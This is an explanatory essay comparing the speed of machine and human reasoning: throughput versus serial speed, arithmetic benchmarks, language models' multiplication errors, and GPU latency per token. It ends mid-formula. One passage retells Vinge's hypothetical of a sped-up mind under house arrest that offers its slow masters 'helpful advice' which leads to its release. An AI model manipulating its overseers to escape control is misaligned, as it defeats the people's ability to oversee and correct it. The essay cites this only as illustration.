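# Could artificial reasoning become many orders of magnitude faster than human reasoning?

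## What it would mean to reason many orders of magnitude faster

People usually judge the speed of artificial reasoning by comparing how long a machine and a person take to solve the same problem. Machines have been far faster at arithmetic since the first electronic computers, but their speed relative to humans in planning, research, argument and judgement is disputed. AISafety.info's *Will AI be able to think faster than humans?*, an explainer by a team of specialists and volunteers, says computers add and multiply over a billion times faster than humans, which is more than nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It also says future systems "could become orders of magnitude faster at everything".

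Ege Erdil (2024) disagreed in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, and in the discussion under his post he compared machine and human speeds on two tasks. A person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second. A language model of that time produced about 50 tokens a second, where a token is usually a word or part of one. Erdil counted that as 20 words, which makes the model 20 times faster at producing text, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. For multiplying 32-bit integers, which are whole numbers of up to ten digits, he put the machine's advantage at ten orders of magnitude or more, at least 500 million times its advantage in producing text.

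The figure for text is rough and dated. Using the common rule of thumb that three English words make four tokens would raise it to 1.6 orders of magnitude. Hardware and software have also become faster. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), a collection of benchmark reports from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a server with eight GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) that produces nearly 500 tokens a second for a single user. That adds one more order of magnitude, which still leaves a gap of seven or more between text and multiplication.

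### Serial speed and throughput

A machine can be fast in two senses. Serial speed is how quickly one reasoner completes steps that each depend on the step before. Throughput is how much work a system completes per second across all the tasks it runs side by side. A system can have high throughput but ordinary serial speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that one Nvidia B300 chip serving the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 handled 1,779 tokens a second in total, while each user received 50. A second chip would double the total but leave each user's rate at 50.

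Operators can generate text faster for each user if they accept less total output from each chip. In a configuration that SemiAnalysis tested in 2026, raising the rate for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. The faster setting costs more per user because fewer users share the cost of the chips.

The distinction matters for reasoning because a train of thought is a sequence. A standard language model cannot write its hundredth token until it has the previous ninety-nine, and people face much the same constraint. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little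 sooner than one.

Erdil prefers throughput as a measure of what AI can do to the world. He estimates that all human brains together perform the equivalent of 8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations a second. If the world's AI systems performed orders of magnitude more, he would agree that their cognition had become faster in an important sense. His estimate assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for one brain, and a commenter objected that such a figure describes activity inside the brain. Some other process might produce the same thoughts with far less computation. Even with that much machine thinking, the world could still have no single reasoner that reached a hard conclusion quickly.

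### An accounting of task time

The time a reasoner needs for a task splits into parts:

**task time = number of serial steps × time per step + waiting time**

For a language model, the natural step is one token. Waiting time is the time spent on tools, experiments, other people or physical processes. Suppose a model reasons for 10,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, then waits five minutes for a test program to finish. The reasoning takes 200 seconds and the whole task takes 500. Hardware that ran the model ten times faster would cut the reasoning to 20 seconds and the task to 320. A better model that ran at the original speed but needed only 1,000 tokens would save the same amount of time.

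In this example, thinking ten times faster makes the whole task only about 1.6 times faster. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an everyday example. Someone spends three hours on a shopping trip, two riding a horse and one picking out groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but picking out groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

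The formula helps identify which term a claimed advantage belongs to, but it is true by definition and predicts none of its terms. It also doesn't define a step, and nobody has settled what counts as one in a brain. The terms can affect one another. A larger model may need fewer steps but take longer over each one. A team of copies shortens the chain of steps only where the task divides into parts that can proceed separately, and good planning can remove some of the waiting.

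### Two ways to measure a lead

Comparing how long a human and a machine take assumes that their results are equally good. The speed ratio at equal quality is the time a human needs for a result divided by the time a machine needs for an equally good one. The quality margin at equal time is how much better the machine's answer is when both have had the same amount of time, such as an hour.

Comparing skill at equal time can give a very different result from comparing speed at equal skill, as chess in 1997 shows. Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, but Erdil recalled that programs on commercial hardware still played at only 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. Kasparov was rated near 2,800, so at equal time an ordinary computer was 300 to 400 points weaker than the best human. Erdil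 argued that the same program would have matched top players if it had orders of magnitude more time than they did, which means its speed ratio at equal skill was far below one.

Another participant in the thread doubted that extra time would have helped so much. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move, humans of that period gained more from the extra time than programs did, because they searched the important lines more selectively. A third participant pointed out that Erdil had given the extra time only to the machine. Both can be right, and their points show that a speed ratio depends on the quality required and the time each side may take, as well as on the machine.

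Speed comparisons that ignore the quality of the output produce large numbers that mean little. One commenter calculated that a language model producing 50 tokens a second writes 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a developer manages, but conceded that models of the time could write little except boilerplate and code for brand-new projects. Erdil replied that a program emitting random tokens would be faster still. He would call GPT-4 a faster thinker than its predecessor GPT-3.5 on any task of some difficulty, even though GPT-3.5 produced each token faster.

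The speed ratio has no meaningful value when one side cannot do the task. A system that never solves the problem is "neither faster nor slower", as one commenter put it. In the same thread, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the example that nobody in 2024 could give a language model seed capital and an email account and expect a successful company. The model and human founders were doing different things, so he saw no meaning in comparing their speeds.

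Restricting the comparison to tasks that both humans and AI can do solves this problem but introduces a bias. One participant claimed that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done so far faster than people. Erdil considered this close to a tautology, since people credit a machine with a skill only after it beats the best humans at a normal pace. When Go programs played at the level of good amateurs, nobody said that computers were superhuman at Go but far too slow. The record of AI successes therefore overstates how regularly speed accompanies ability. Another commenter proposed comparing times on the hardest tasks that both can solve, which would partly correct the bias.

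### Speed and quality of thought

Bostrom drew a related distinction in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be faster at the tasks they can do. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects and works best on tasks that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide that summarises these distinctions, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking better cakes, and baking more cakes.

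Bostrom wrote in the online magazine Edge in 2009 that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, but that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more than processing power. He also thought that each form of superintelligence could in time produce the others. For example, a mind that was only faster could use its extra time to work out how to build a better one.

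In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak" from "strong" superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind would be something more. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, greatly sped up, could reach even one human insight after living through a thousand years as a dog. He plainly expected the answer to be no, although he allowed that the result might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind first.

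Even the weak kind seemed formidable to Vinge. He asked readers to imagine being under house arrest, with masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would, over some years of their own time, think of "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. Ten such years would last about five minutes for the masters. The example depends on the prisoner already being clever enough to find a way out, which the dog is not.

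Speed and quality are not wholly separate in a formal sense, because a person with enough paper and patience can execute any computer program by hand, including one that plays better chess than that person ever will. A commenter under Erdil's post observed that, by the same reasoning, superhuman but slow chess has existed since someone first wrote down a valid procedure for searching the tree of possible moves. But some programs take too many steps to run by hand in practice. Erdil estimated that a leading language model of 2024 needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² arithmetic operations for each token, which is a word or piece of one. At one operation a second, a person would need 3,000 to 30,000 years to produce a single token, so for practical purposes a difference in steps that large is a difference in what a mind can do.

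### The sizes people have claimed

Published claims about the advantage of AI run from ten times human speed to a million times and beyond:

- **10 to 100 times, at the least:** Byrnes, in the 2024 thread, for a future AI doing all the work of a company founder, wherever it does not have to wait for other people.
- **10 to 100 times:** Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in 2024, for the rate at which "powerful AI" would absorb information and generate actions (Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*).
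- **Hundreds of times:** Amodei again, in an essay of January 2026 that Gizmodo quoted.
- **10,000 times:** If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the supplement to the 2025 book, for human-style thought on existing hardware; the same page allows "millions or billions" as physically possible.
- **10,000 to a million times:** Bostrom, in 2014, for a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, in a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces. At the upper figure the copy would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.
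- **Millions of times or more:** AISafety.info, undated, for strategy and theoretical breakthroughs, with brain emulation as the argument that such speeds are possible.

These estimates measure different things. Amodei explains in a footnote that his 2024 range is roughly the speed of that year's systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. This is a rate of reading and writing, and it is close to Erdil's figure for text. Byrnes's range is for whole jobs, excluding time spent waiting. The claims of 10,000 times and above are based on the speed of hardware components or of signals in a brain. They compare the time per step, so they apply to whole thoughts only if the machine doesn't need many more sequential steps than the brain does.

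## How far machines lead in exact calculation

Arithmetic shows the widest measured gap between machines and people of any skill. It is also easy to compare, because an answer is either right or wrong and both can follow the same written procedure. Estimating the size of the gap requires a figure for how fast people calculate and a choice between the serial speed of one processor and the combined throughput of millions.

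### How fast people calculate

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compared calculating machines with a person using pencil and paper. In his unit, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. He based the human figures on his own tests, a monograph by the adding-machine company Burroughs, and estimates by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 single-digit products, so 80 seconds is 3.2 seconds per product, including the carrying and the final addition.

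Skilled people calculate faster than ordinary adults, but even a champion is less than ten times as fast. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan and a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry. The abacus champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers of three to six digits, while the calculator operator took 120. The two drew at multiplication and division. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about 4.5 times as fast as someone using pencil and paper. If that ratio held for multiplication, the champion would take 0.7 seconds per digit product. Few people are that fast. In the 1950s, holders of the lowest Japanese abacus licence were only about 10 percent faster than someone calculating by hand.

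Before the Second World War, the best calculating machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as manual calculation. In 1909, Burroughs advertised that a clerk using its machine could add in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. Computing power began to grow much faster around 1944. By 2006, computing power on Nordhaus's index was about two trillion times that of manual calculation, or 12.3 orders of magnitude greater.

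Nordhaus reached that total by linking several measures: addition times for the earliest machines, broader measures of calculating speed for the middle of the century, and suites of modern programs (file compression, chess, image recognition) for recent computers. Nobody has timed a person with a pencil on the modern suites, so the comparison with recent computers is indirect. He warns that the estimates for machines before 1945 may contain large errors, although a threefold error would matter little in a total of two trillion.

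In his figures, the gain comes from faster cycles and more work per cycle. He puts manual calculation at one cycle every ten seconds, while the typical computer of 2000 to 2006 ran at 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, which is 18 billion times as fast. The same computers had about 840 billion times the computing power of a person. The remaining factor of 47 reflects how much more work a processor does in each cycle.

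### Two 1,000-digit numbers

In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Newman (2025) compares people and machines more directly, using the task of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, which both can do. Newman claims that the processor in a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime.

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which here means a million single-digit products, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* explains. At one or two seconds each, these would take a person 12 to 23 days without sleep, or 37 days at Nordhaus's ordinary pace of 3.2 seconds. Eight-hour working days would triple these times, so Newman's estimate of "weeks" is fair.

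GMP, a widely used free software library for large numbers, multiplied two 512-bit numbers (about 154 decimal digits each) in 69 nanoseconds on a 2017 MacBook Pro, according to *Multiprecision Arithmetic for Cryptology in C++* (2018). A 1,000-digit number is 6.5 times as long, and the work in the multiplication method taught in school grows with the square of the length, so multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers should take about 42 times as long, or 2.9 microseconds. This is probably an overestimate, because in the same tests doubling the length from 256 to 512 bits raised the time by a factor of only 2.3, rather than 4.

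The result is much the same on a newer chip. *Leveraging SIMD for Accelerating Large-number Arithmetic* (2026) reports that GMP multiplied two 256-bit numbers in 53.4 clock cycles on one server processor. With the same scaling, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers would take about 9,000 cycles, or 3 microseconds at three billion cycles a second.

Dividing one to two million seconds by 2.9 microseconds gives a ratio between 340 billion and 690 billion, and Nordhaus's slower pace raises it to 1.1 trillion. The lead is therefore close to twelve orders of magnitude. Newman's claim about the phone also holds. Someone who multiplied day and night for 60 years would finish roughly 1,300 such products, while the laptop could do over 300,000 in a second, and a phone a hundred times slower could do over 3,000.

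These figures assume the person's answer is correct, which it almost certainly would not be. Someone who got 999 of every thousand steps right would still make about a thousand mistakes. Finding and fixing them would take more time, so the speed ratio at equal accuracy is larger than these figures suggest.

### One processor and a whole machine

The laptop result is for one processor core working on one problem, which is the closest thing in arithmetic to serial speed. Even one core does some work in parallel, because it can overlap instructions that do not depend on each other's results. *A Comparative Analysis of ARM and x86-64 Laptop-Class Processors* (2026) reports that an Apple M3 completed 3.7 instructions per clock cycle while calculating Fibonacci numbers and 5.4 while multiplying matrices. An older AMD laptop chip completed 2.5 and 2.8. This overlap adds less than one order of magnitude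 to the core's speed.

Larger machines get their speed almost entirely from throughput. LineShine, in Shenzhen, ranked first in both the June and November 2026 editions of TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test (TOP500, 2026). Its processors run at only 1.55 billion cycles a second, slower than the 2017 laptop, but it has 13.8 million cores, each completing about 100 operations per cycle.

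This test involves adding and multiplying numbers with about 16 digits. At Nordhaus's pace, a person would need 22 seconds for each addition and nearly 14 minutes for each multiplication. If the test has equal numbers of both, LineShine's throughput is about 10²¹ times one person's. All eight billion people on Earth working together would still be eleven orders of magnitude slower.

When each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, LineShine's lead over a person falls to between ten and twelve orders of magnitude, no larger than a laptop's. Such a calculation can advance by at most one step per clock cycle, however many cores the machine has.

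Chips for artificial intelligence perform even more operations a second by giving up precision. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, an American machine with over 4,000 AMD MI355X chips. Lux can perform 317 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, and 20 × 10¹⁸ on 8-bit numbers, which hold one or two. Each chip can therefore perform about 8 × 10¹³ 64-bit operations a second, or 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit ones. Neural networks work well with low-precision arithmetic, which is why most AI computing now uses it.

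The largest AI data centres do not appear in the supercomputer ranking. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the two biggest together have the computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second per chip, they would perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, nearly a thousand times LineShine's figure on the standard test. These totals measure how much arithmetic the sites can do in parallel, not the speed of a mind, and a single multiplication takes at least as long there as on a laptop.

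### Why the gap is so large

The laptop takes 2.9 microseconds to do the equivalent of a million single-digit multiplications, or about 340 billion a second. Its clock speed of 2.3 billion cycles a second accounts for nine of the roughly twelve orders of magnitude in its lead over a person. Most of the rest comes from multiplying larger numbers at each step. A person multiplies one digit by another, while the processor multiplies 64-bit words that each hold about 19 digits, so one machine multiplication replaces about 370 single-digit ones. Each machine multiplication takes two or three cycles.

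Because the procedure for multiplication is short and completely specified, an engineer can build all of it into a small circuit and repeat it billions of times without change. No step requires judgement or knowledge of what the numbers are for. Newman estimates that a handful of atoms could encode one of the elementary operations and complete it in a fraction of a nanosecond.

A better procedure can also reduce the number of steps, for people as well as machines. In 1960 the Soviet student Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to multiply numbers using fewer multiplications and more additions. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method needs four digit products. Karatsuba's method needs three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8, and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 10, the number of tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Longer numbers can be split in half repeatedly,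 with three multiplications instead of four at each split.

Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million digit products by the usual method and fewer than 57,000 by Karatsuba's, according to Scientific American. A person using Karatsuba's method could work up to 17 times faster, less the time for the extra additions and bookkeeping. That is about one of the twelve orders of magnitude between person and machine, and the machine can use the same method, so most of the gap comes from the time each step takes.

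Why the human step is so slow is less obvious, because the brain does not seem short of computing power. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimates that one brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 chip performs about as many, but it draws 700 watts and the brain uses 20. Yet a person with a pencil completes about one digit operation a second. If the estimate is right, the brain can perform a million billion operations in that time. The estimate is uncertain, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the mismatch would still be twelve orders of magnitude.

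Newman explains that people can multiply only by using a huge general-purpose brain for the trivial job of handling single digits. They must see the digits, recall a line of the times table, remember the carry, and write the result in the right column. Each step uses general abilities that evolved for something else, and no one can apply the brain's 10¹⁵ operations directly to calculating the product.

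The arithmetic gap therefore mainly measures how poorly the brain is suited to arithmetic. A brain and a chip with similar estimated capacity can differ by many orders of magnitude on one task, so the gap is a poor guide to tasks that suit the brain well. Erdil's own use of the estimate has the same problem. He calculates that a brain has enough capacity to run a leading 2024 language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, but having that capacity doesn't mean the brain can use it that way.

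### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized this observation, which became known as Moravec's paradox, by saying that problems hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa.

Seeing, grasping and walking feel easy because natural selection has refined them in animals for hundreds of millions of years, and people do not notice how much computation they involve. Arithmetic feels hard because nothing in the brain evolved to do it, and most animals, as Newman points out, cannot multiply at all. How hard a problem feels therefore depends more on human evolution than on how much computation the problem requires.

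Newman restates the paradox as a rule that the better suited people are to a task, the harder it will be for AI to catch up. He expects machines to lead most on tasks that break into simple operations under rigid rules, and less on tasks that call for "squishy" judgement, with chess between the two. In February 2025, he gave running a company, raising a child and managing a large project as examples of work that AI could not yet do.

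The rule makes a machine lead in scientific research plausible, but it gives no reason to expect a lead of twelve orders of magnitude. Newman doubts that human researchers are close to any universal limit, because evolution did not select for research ability either. On his account, there may be plenty of room above the best scientists. But the lead in multiplication came only partly from poor human adaptation. It also depended on a procedure that engineers could write down completely and build into a circuit, and nobody has such a procedure for finding the principle behind a set of data.

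The rule is also easy to apply after the fact, because once a machine masters a task, one can always conclude that people were never very good at it. Newman's own example of a remaining human strength was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly solved 92 percent of a public set, but at about $2,900 a puzzle, whereas Newman could usually see the idea in 5 to 10 seconds. He warned that costs would fall, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98 percent at $0.52 a puzzle, as discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Moravec's paradox explains the leads machines already have better than it predicts the order in which they will master other skills.

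### How language models do arithmetic

Although a language model consists entirely of arithmetic, it does not calculate as well as its hardware does. The chip's multiplications combine the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, with its internal signals. When a user asks for 4,817 × 3,962, no circuit receives those two numbers to multiply, so the model has to produce the digits of the answer the way it produces any other text.

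A language model that writes out a multiplication uses trillions of operations to find a product that its chip can compute with one instruction. Erdil estimated in 2024 that each token takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so a multiplication written out in 100 tokens would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Many newer models need fewer operations because they use only part of their network for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion weights but activates only 22 billion at a time. At the usual two operations per active weight, it uses about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so the same multiplication would take about 4 × 10¹².

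The answer is often wrong as well. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a research survey, cites studies from 2023 onwards showing that models get worse quickly as numbers grow longer, especially at multiplication, and struggle most with the middle digits. They can do better on the first digit of a product than on the last, even though the first depends on the whole calculation and the last depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

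Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether models' multiplication errors come from misreading the numbers or from multiplying them incorrectly. They gave models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba the same 10,000 problems as text, as images and, where possible, as speech. On matched tests of perception, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, even where their multiplication had largely failed, so misreading was not the main cause of the errors.

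To predict the failures, Balter and colleagues multiplied the total number of digits in a problem by the number of nonzero digits. This "arithmetic load" is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy fell steeply as the load rose and was often near zero beyond 100. A person with a pencil would need 80 seconds for a problem of that size and could reasonably hope to get it right.

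They also offer a simple model of why length matters so much. If each elementary step fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting all *N* steps right is

**P(correct) = (1 − p)ᴺ**

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a calculation of 25 steps succeeds 78 percent of the time, and one of 100 steps only 37 percent. These figures are approximate because real errors are not fully independent, but the same reasoning applies to people. A person would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps or lower to have an even chance of getting a million steps right. Processors routinely meet that standard, but people and language models do not come near it.

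The pattern in the models' mistakes gives some idea of what they do instead of following the school method. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models and allowed no written working. Qwen3.5-2B got two-thirds of the problems right when neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5 percent when both had three. Its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1 percent. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent by chance.

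A wrong answer can still be nearly the right size and correctly odd or even. Bolton and colleagues connect this with earlier work on how models represent numbers, and summarise a 2024 study which found that some parts of a network estimate an answer's rough size while others handle remainders, such as whether a number is even. The model seems to combine these partial clues instead of carrying digits from column to column. It is unclear how general this is, because the effect was much weaker in a smaller Qwen model and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested, which were also far less accurate.

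Larger models do much better when they can write out their reasoning at length. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all compared and sorted numbers perfectly and were excellent at addition. Models that used little or no reasoning did poorly on multiplication and division. Those that reasoned at length did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

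At 50 tokens a second, a language model would take 100 to 600 seconds to multiply two 15-digit numbers through written reasoning. A person working at Nordhaus's pace would take 720 seconds. The hardware is nearly twelve orders of magnitude faster than a person, but the model's written reasoning is less than one order of magnitude faster. Kreitner and colleagues add that the true results may be worse, since they could not rule out that the commercial models used an undisclosed calculator.

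Language models can do advanced mathematics despite being weak at arithmetic. Bolton and colleagues note that such models have helped settle open research problems, including some conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Calculation and mathematical reasoning are separate skills in these models, so strength in one is only weak evidence of strength in the other.

### Calling a calculator

A language model does not have to multiply unaided. Many AI products let the model call a calculator or run a short program, which gives the right answer if the model enters the right numbers. People can do the same, so the useful comparison is between a person with a calculator and a model with one, and the result depends on how quickly each can enter the problem.

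The table below works this out for two 15-digit numbers. It assumes that a language model generates 50 tokens a second at an ordinary rate and 500 at a fast one, that a tool call takes about 50 tokens, and that a person types two digits a second.

| Method | Time | Speed relative to pencil and paper |
|---|---|---|
| Person with pencil and paper | 12 minutes | 1 |
| Person with a calculator | 15 seconds | about 50 times |
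| Model reasoning in text, 5,000 to 30,000 tokens | 10 to 600 seconds | about 1 to 70 times |
| Model calling a calculator | 0.1 to 1 second, plus waiting | up to 700 to 7,000 times |
| Model with each number as one token | 2 to 20 milliseconds | 36,000 to 360,000 times |
| Processor instruction | about 1 nanosecond | about 700 billion times |

When the human and the model both use a calculator, the model is 15 to 150 times faster, not counting any wait for the tool. This is essentially its lead in producing text, since nearly all the time goes into writing the call. If the tool takes half a second to respond, the fast model's lead falls from 150 to 25. Writing the call takes an even larger share of the time for two 1,000-digit numbers, because copying the 2,000 digits takes seconds even at the fast rate, while multiplying the numbers takes 3 microseconds.

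If the numbers are already in a file, a model can write a few lines of code that multiply a million pairs, but a person who can program can run the same code just as fast. The model's advantage is that it writes the code in seconds where a person may take minutes, a difference of one or two orders of magnitude. This advantage shrinks for long calculations, because most of the total time is then spent running the code, which takes equally long for both.

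Kreitner and colleagues object that a model using an outside tool for arithmetic must recognise each calculation, set it up correctly and wait for the result, and that each step adds delay and a chance of error. The model also can't get exact intermediate results from the tool within a forward pass, the single run through the network that produces a token. They regard both calculators and long reasoning chains as crutches.

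Kreitner and colleagues instead propose changing how numbers enter the model. Existing models split a long number into several tokens, sometimes one for each digit. The proposed method represents the whole number as one token, using the binary format in which processors store such numbers. Small language models trained this way learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. People can't make a comparable change, because the brain has no way to connect directly to a multiplication circuit. Better integration could therefore give machines an advantage over people with calculators, though most of that advantage has yet to be realized.

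The last two rows of the table show how fast a model could multiply. If it produced each product as a single token, it would be four to six orders of magnitude faster than a person with a pencil, but still at least a million times slower than the chip it runs on. The multiplication itself would take up almost none of the time, and the limit would be the 2 to 20 milliseconds the model needs for one forward pass.

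## How long one step of machine reasoning takes

Claims that machines will think at least 10,000 times faster than people are based on the speed of components, and usually leave out the milliseconds a forward pass takes.

### Transistors and neurons

Transistors can switch billions of times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, say that even the fastest neurons spike about a hundred times a second. Even at one billion switches a second, a transistor switches 10⁹ / 10² = 10⁷ times as often as such a neuron spikes, a difference of seven orders of magnitude.

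Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a transistor switching once can't do everything a neuron does when it spikes. They describe a simple machine that stores which neurons are firing and uses hard-wired rules to work out which will fire next. It would run at the speed of its transistors, but it would probably not think as a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and duration. It also couldn't learn, because its rules are fixed.

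They therefore allow for a much more complicated spike. Suppose hundreds of transistors represent its strength and have to switch 1,000 times in sequence as the spike travels. At a billion switches a second, that takes a microsecond. A neuron firing 100 times a second takes 10 milliseconds per spike, so the machine is still 10,000 times faster.

This allowance covers only passing on a spike. The neuron also has to combine its inputs and fire or stay silent, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no consensus on how many transistors that would take. They would be surprised if the shortest possible chain needed well over a thousand switches. Their figure of 10,000 is an estimate of what physics permits for purpose-built circuits, and no existing computer works that way.

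A similar argument compares signal speeds. Signals travel at about 200 million metres a second in a computer and roughly 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres, a ratio of two million. How much time this saves depends on how far the signals have to travel, which can be much farther in a data centre than in a brain.

### Why a GPU needs milliseconds

Erdil argues against this kind of comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. His main point is that a GPU does nothing useful in a single clock cycle. On the A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020 that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, reading from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 cycles, and from the next, 200 to 350.

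A neural network does most of its work by multiplying its internal signals by matrices, which are large grids of weights. An A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds, over 6,000 cycles, to complete any matrix multiplication at all. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every multiplication needs the result of the one before:

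**200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token**

That is 50 tokens a second. Erdil thought this explained why nobody in 2024 was serving large models much faster. But his 20 milliseconds was closer to an economic limit than a physical one, because the 100 microseconds applies only if the operator wants to use the chip efficiently. With the 4.5-microsecond minimum, the same chain would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second.

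Several commenters defended the comparison with neurons. One pointed out that Erdil's complaint applies equally to the brain, where the interval between two spikes is too short for any useful thinking. The ratio of component speeds could still be a fair guide if brains and chips need a similar number of their fastest cycles for each useful step, but nobody has shown that they do.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed giving every weight its own circuit. An H100 has about 564,000 multiplying units and reuses them for all the weights in a model. Giving each weight its own unit in a model with 175 billion weights would take 310,000 times as much silicon, but every layer could then finish within a few clock cycles. The engineer assumed that the brain runs at one or two thousand cycles a second and estimated that such a machine would run one to two million times faster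 than the brain.

In a further reply, the commenter argued that a brain's computation could run several orders of magnitude faster on a chip, because chips have a much higher power density and designers usually use extra power to raise the clock speed. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick, while the brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. This comparison overstates the chip's advantage because it leaves out the cooling and power equipment, which takes up far more space than the silicon.

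Erdil replied to the engineer that a machine's size would limit its speed. He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a machine with that many multiplying units would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so if every part had to keep to one clock, the machine would run at 300 times the brain's thousand cycles a second, well short of a million times.

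The engineer replied that nobody would build it with a single clock. Thousands of separate chips would each handle part of a layer and pass the results on through optical links. Erdil doubted that this would help, since each token would still have to travel through all the chips.

He was right that the travel time remains, but his machine was 5,700 times larger than the engineer's. The silicon for 175 billion weights would cover about 310 square metres, or about three square metres for each of 100 layers. Light would cross each layer in six nanoseconds, so crossing all 100 would add only 0.6 microseconds per token. Distance is therefore a serious obstacle for a flat machine with 10¹⁵ units, but it hardly matters for one that holds a 2022 language model.

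### What fills the time

*Inference Economics of Language Models*, by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, divides a forward pass into four parts: arithmetic, reading the weights from memory, sending data between chips, and latency. Latency here means the fixed delay in starting each operation or exchange, however little data it involves.

For a single user, arithmetic is often the smallest part of the time each step takes. A small network with 16 layers, each a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, fills half a gigabyte. An A100 chip can do the arithmetic for one token in 1.6 microseconds but needs 330 microseconds to read the weights from memory, so it spends 99.5 percent of its time waiting for data.

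Operators avoid this waste by processing many users' tokens together. With 256 tokens at once, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 256 times. Reading the weights takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 400, but the two can overlap, so each user waits only slightly longer than before. A GPU can therefore generate far more tokens per second in total than it can for any one user.

A faster way to serve one user is to split each matrix across many chips, so that each has less to read. Epoch AI credits Steinhardt (2022) with working out how much this can gain. Leaving out constant factors, the time for a forward pass is

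**t = L × R³ / C**

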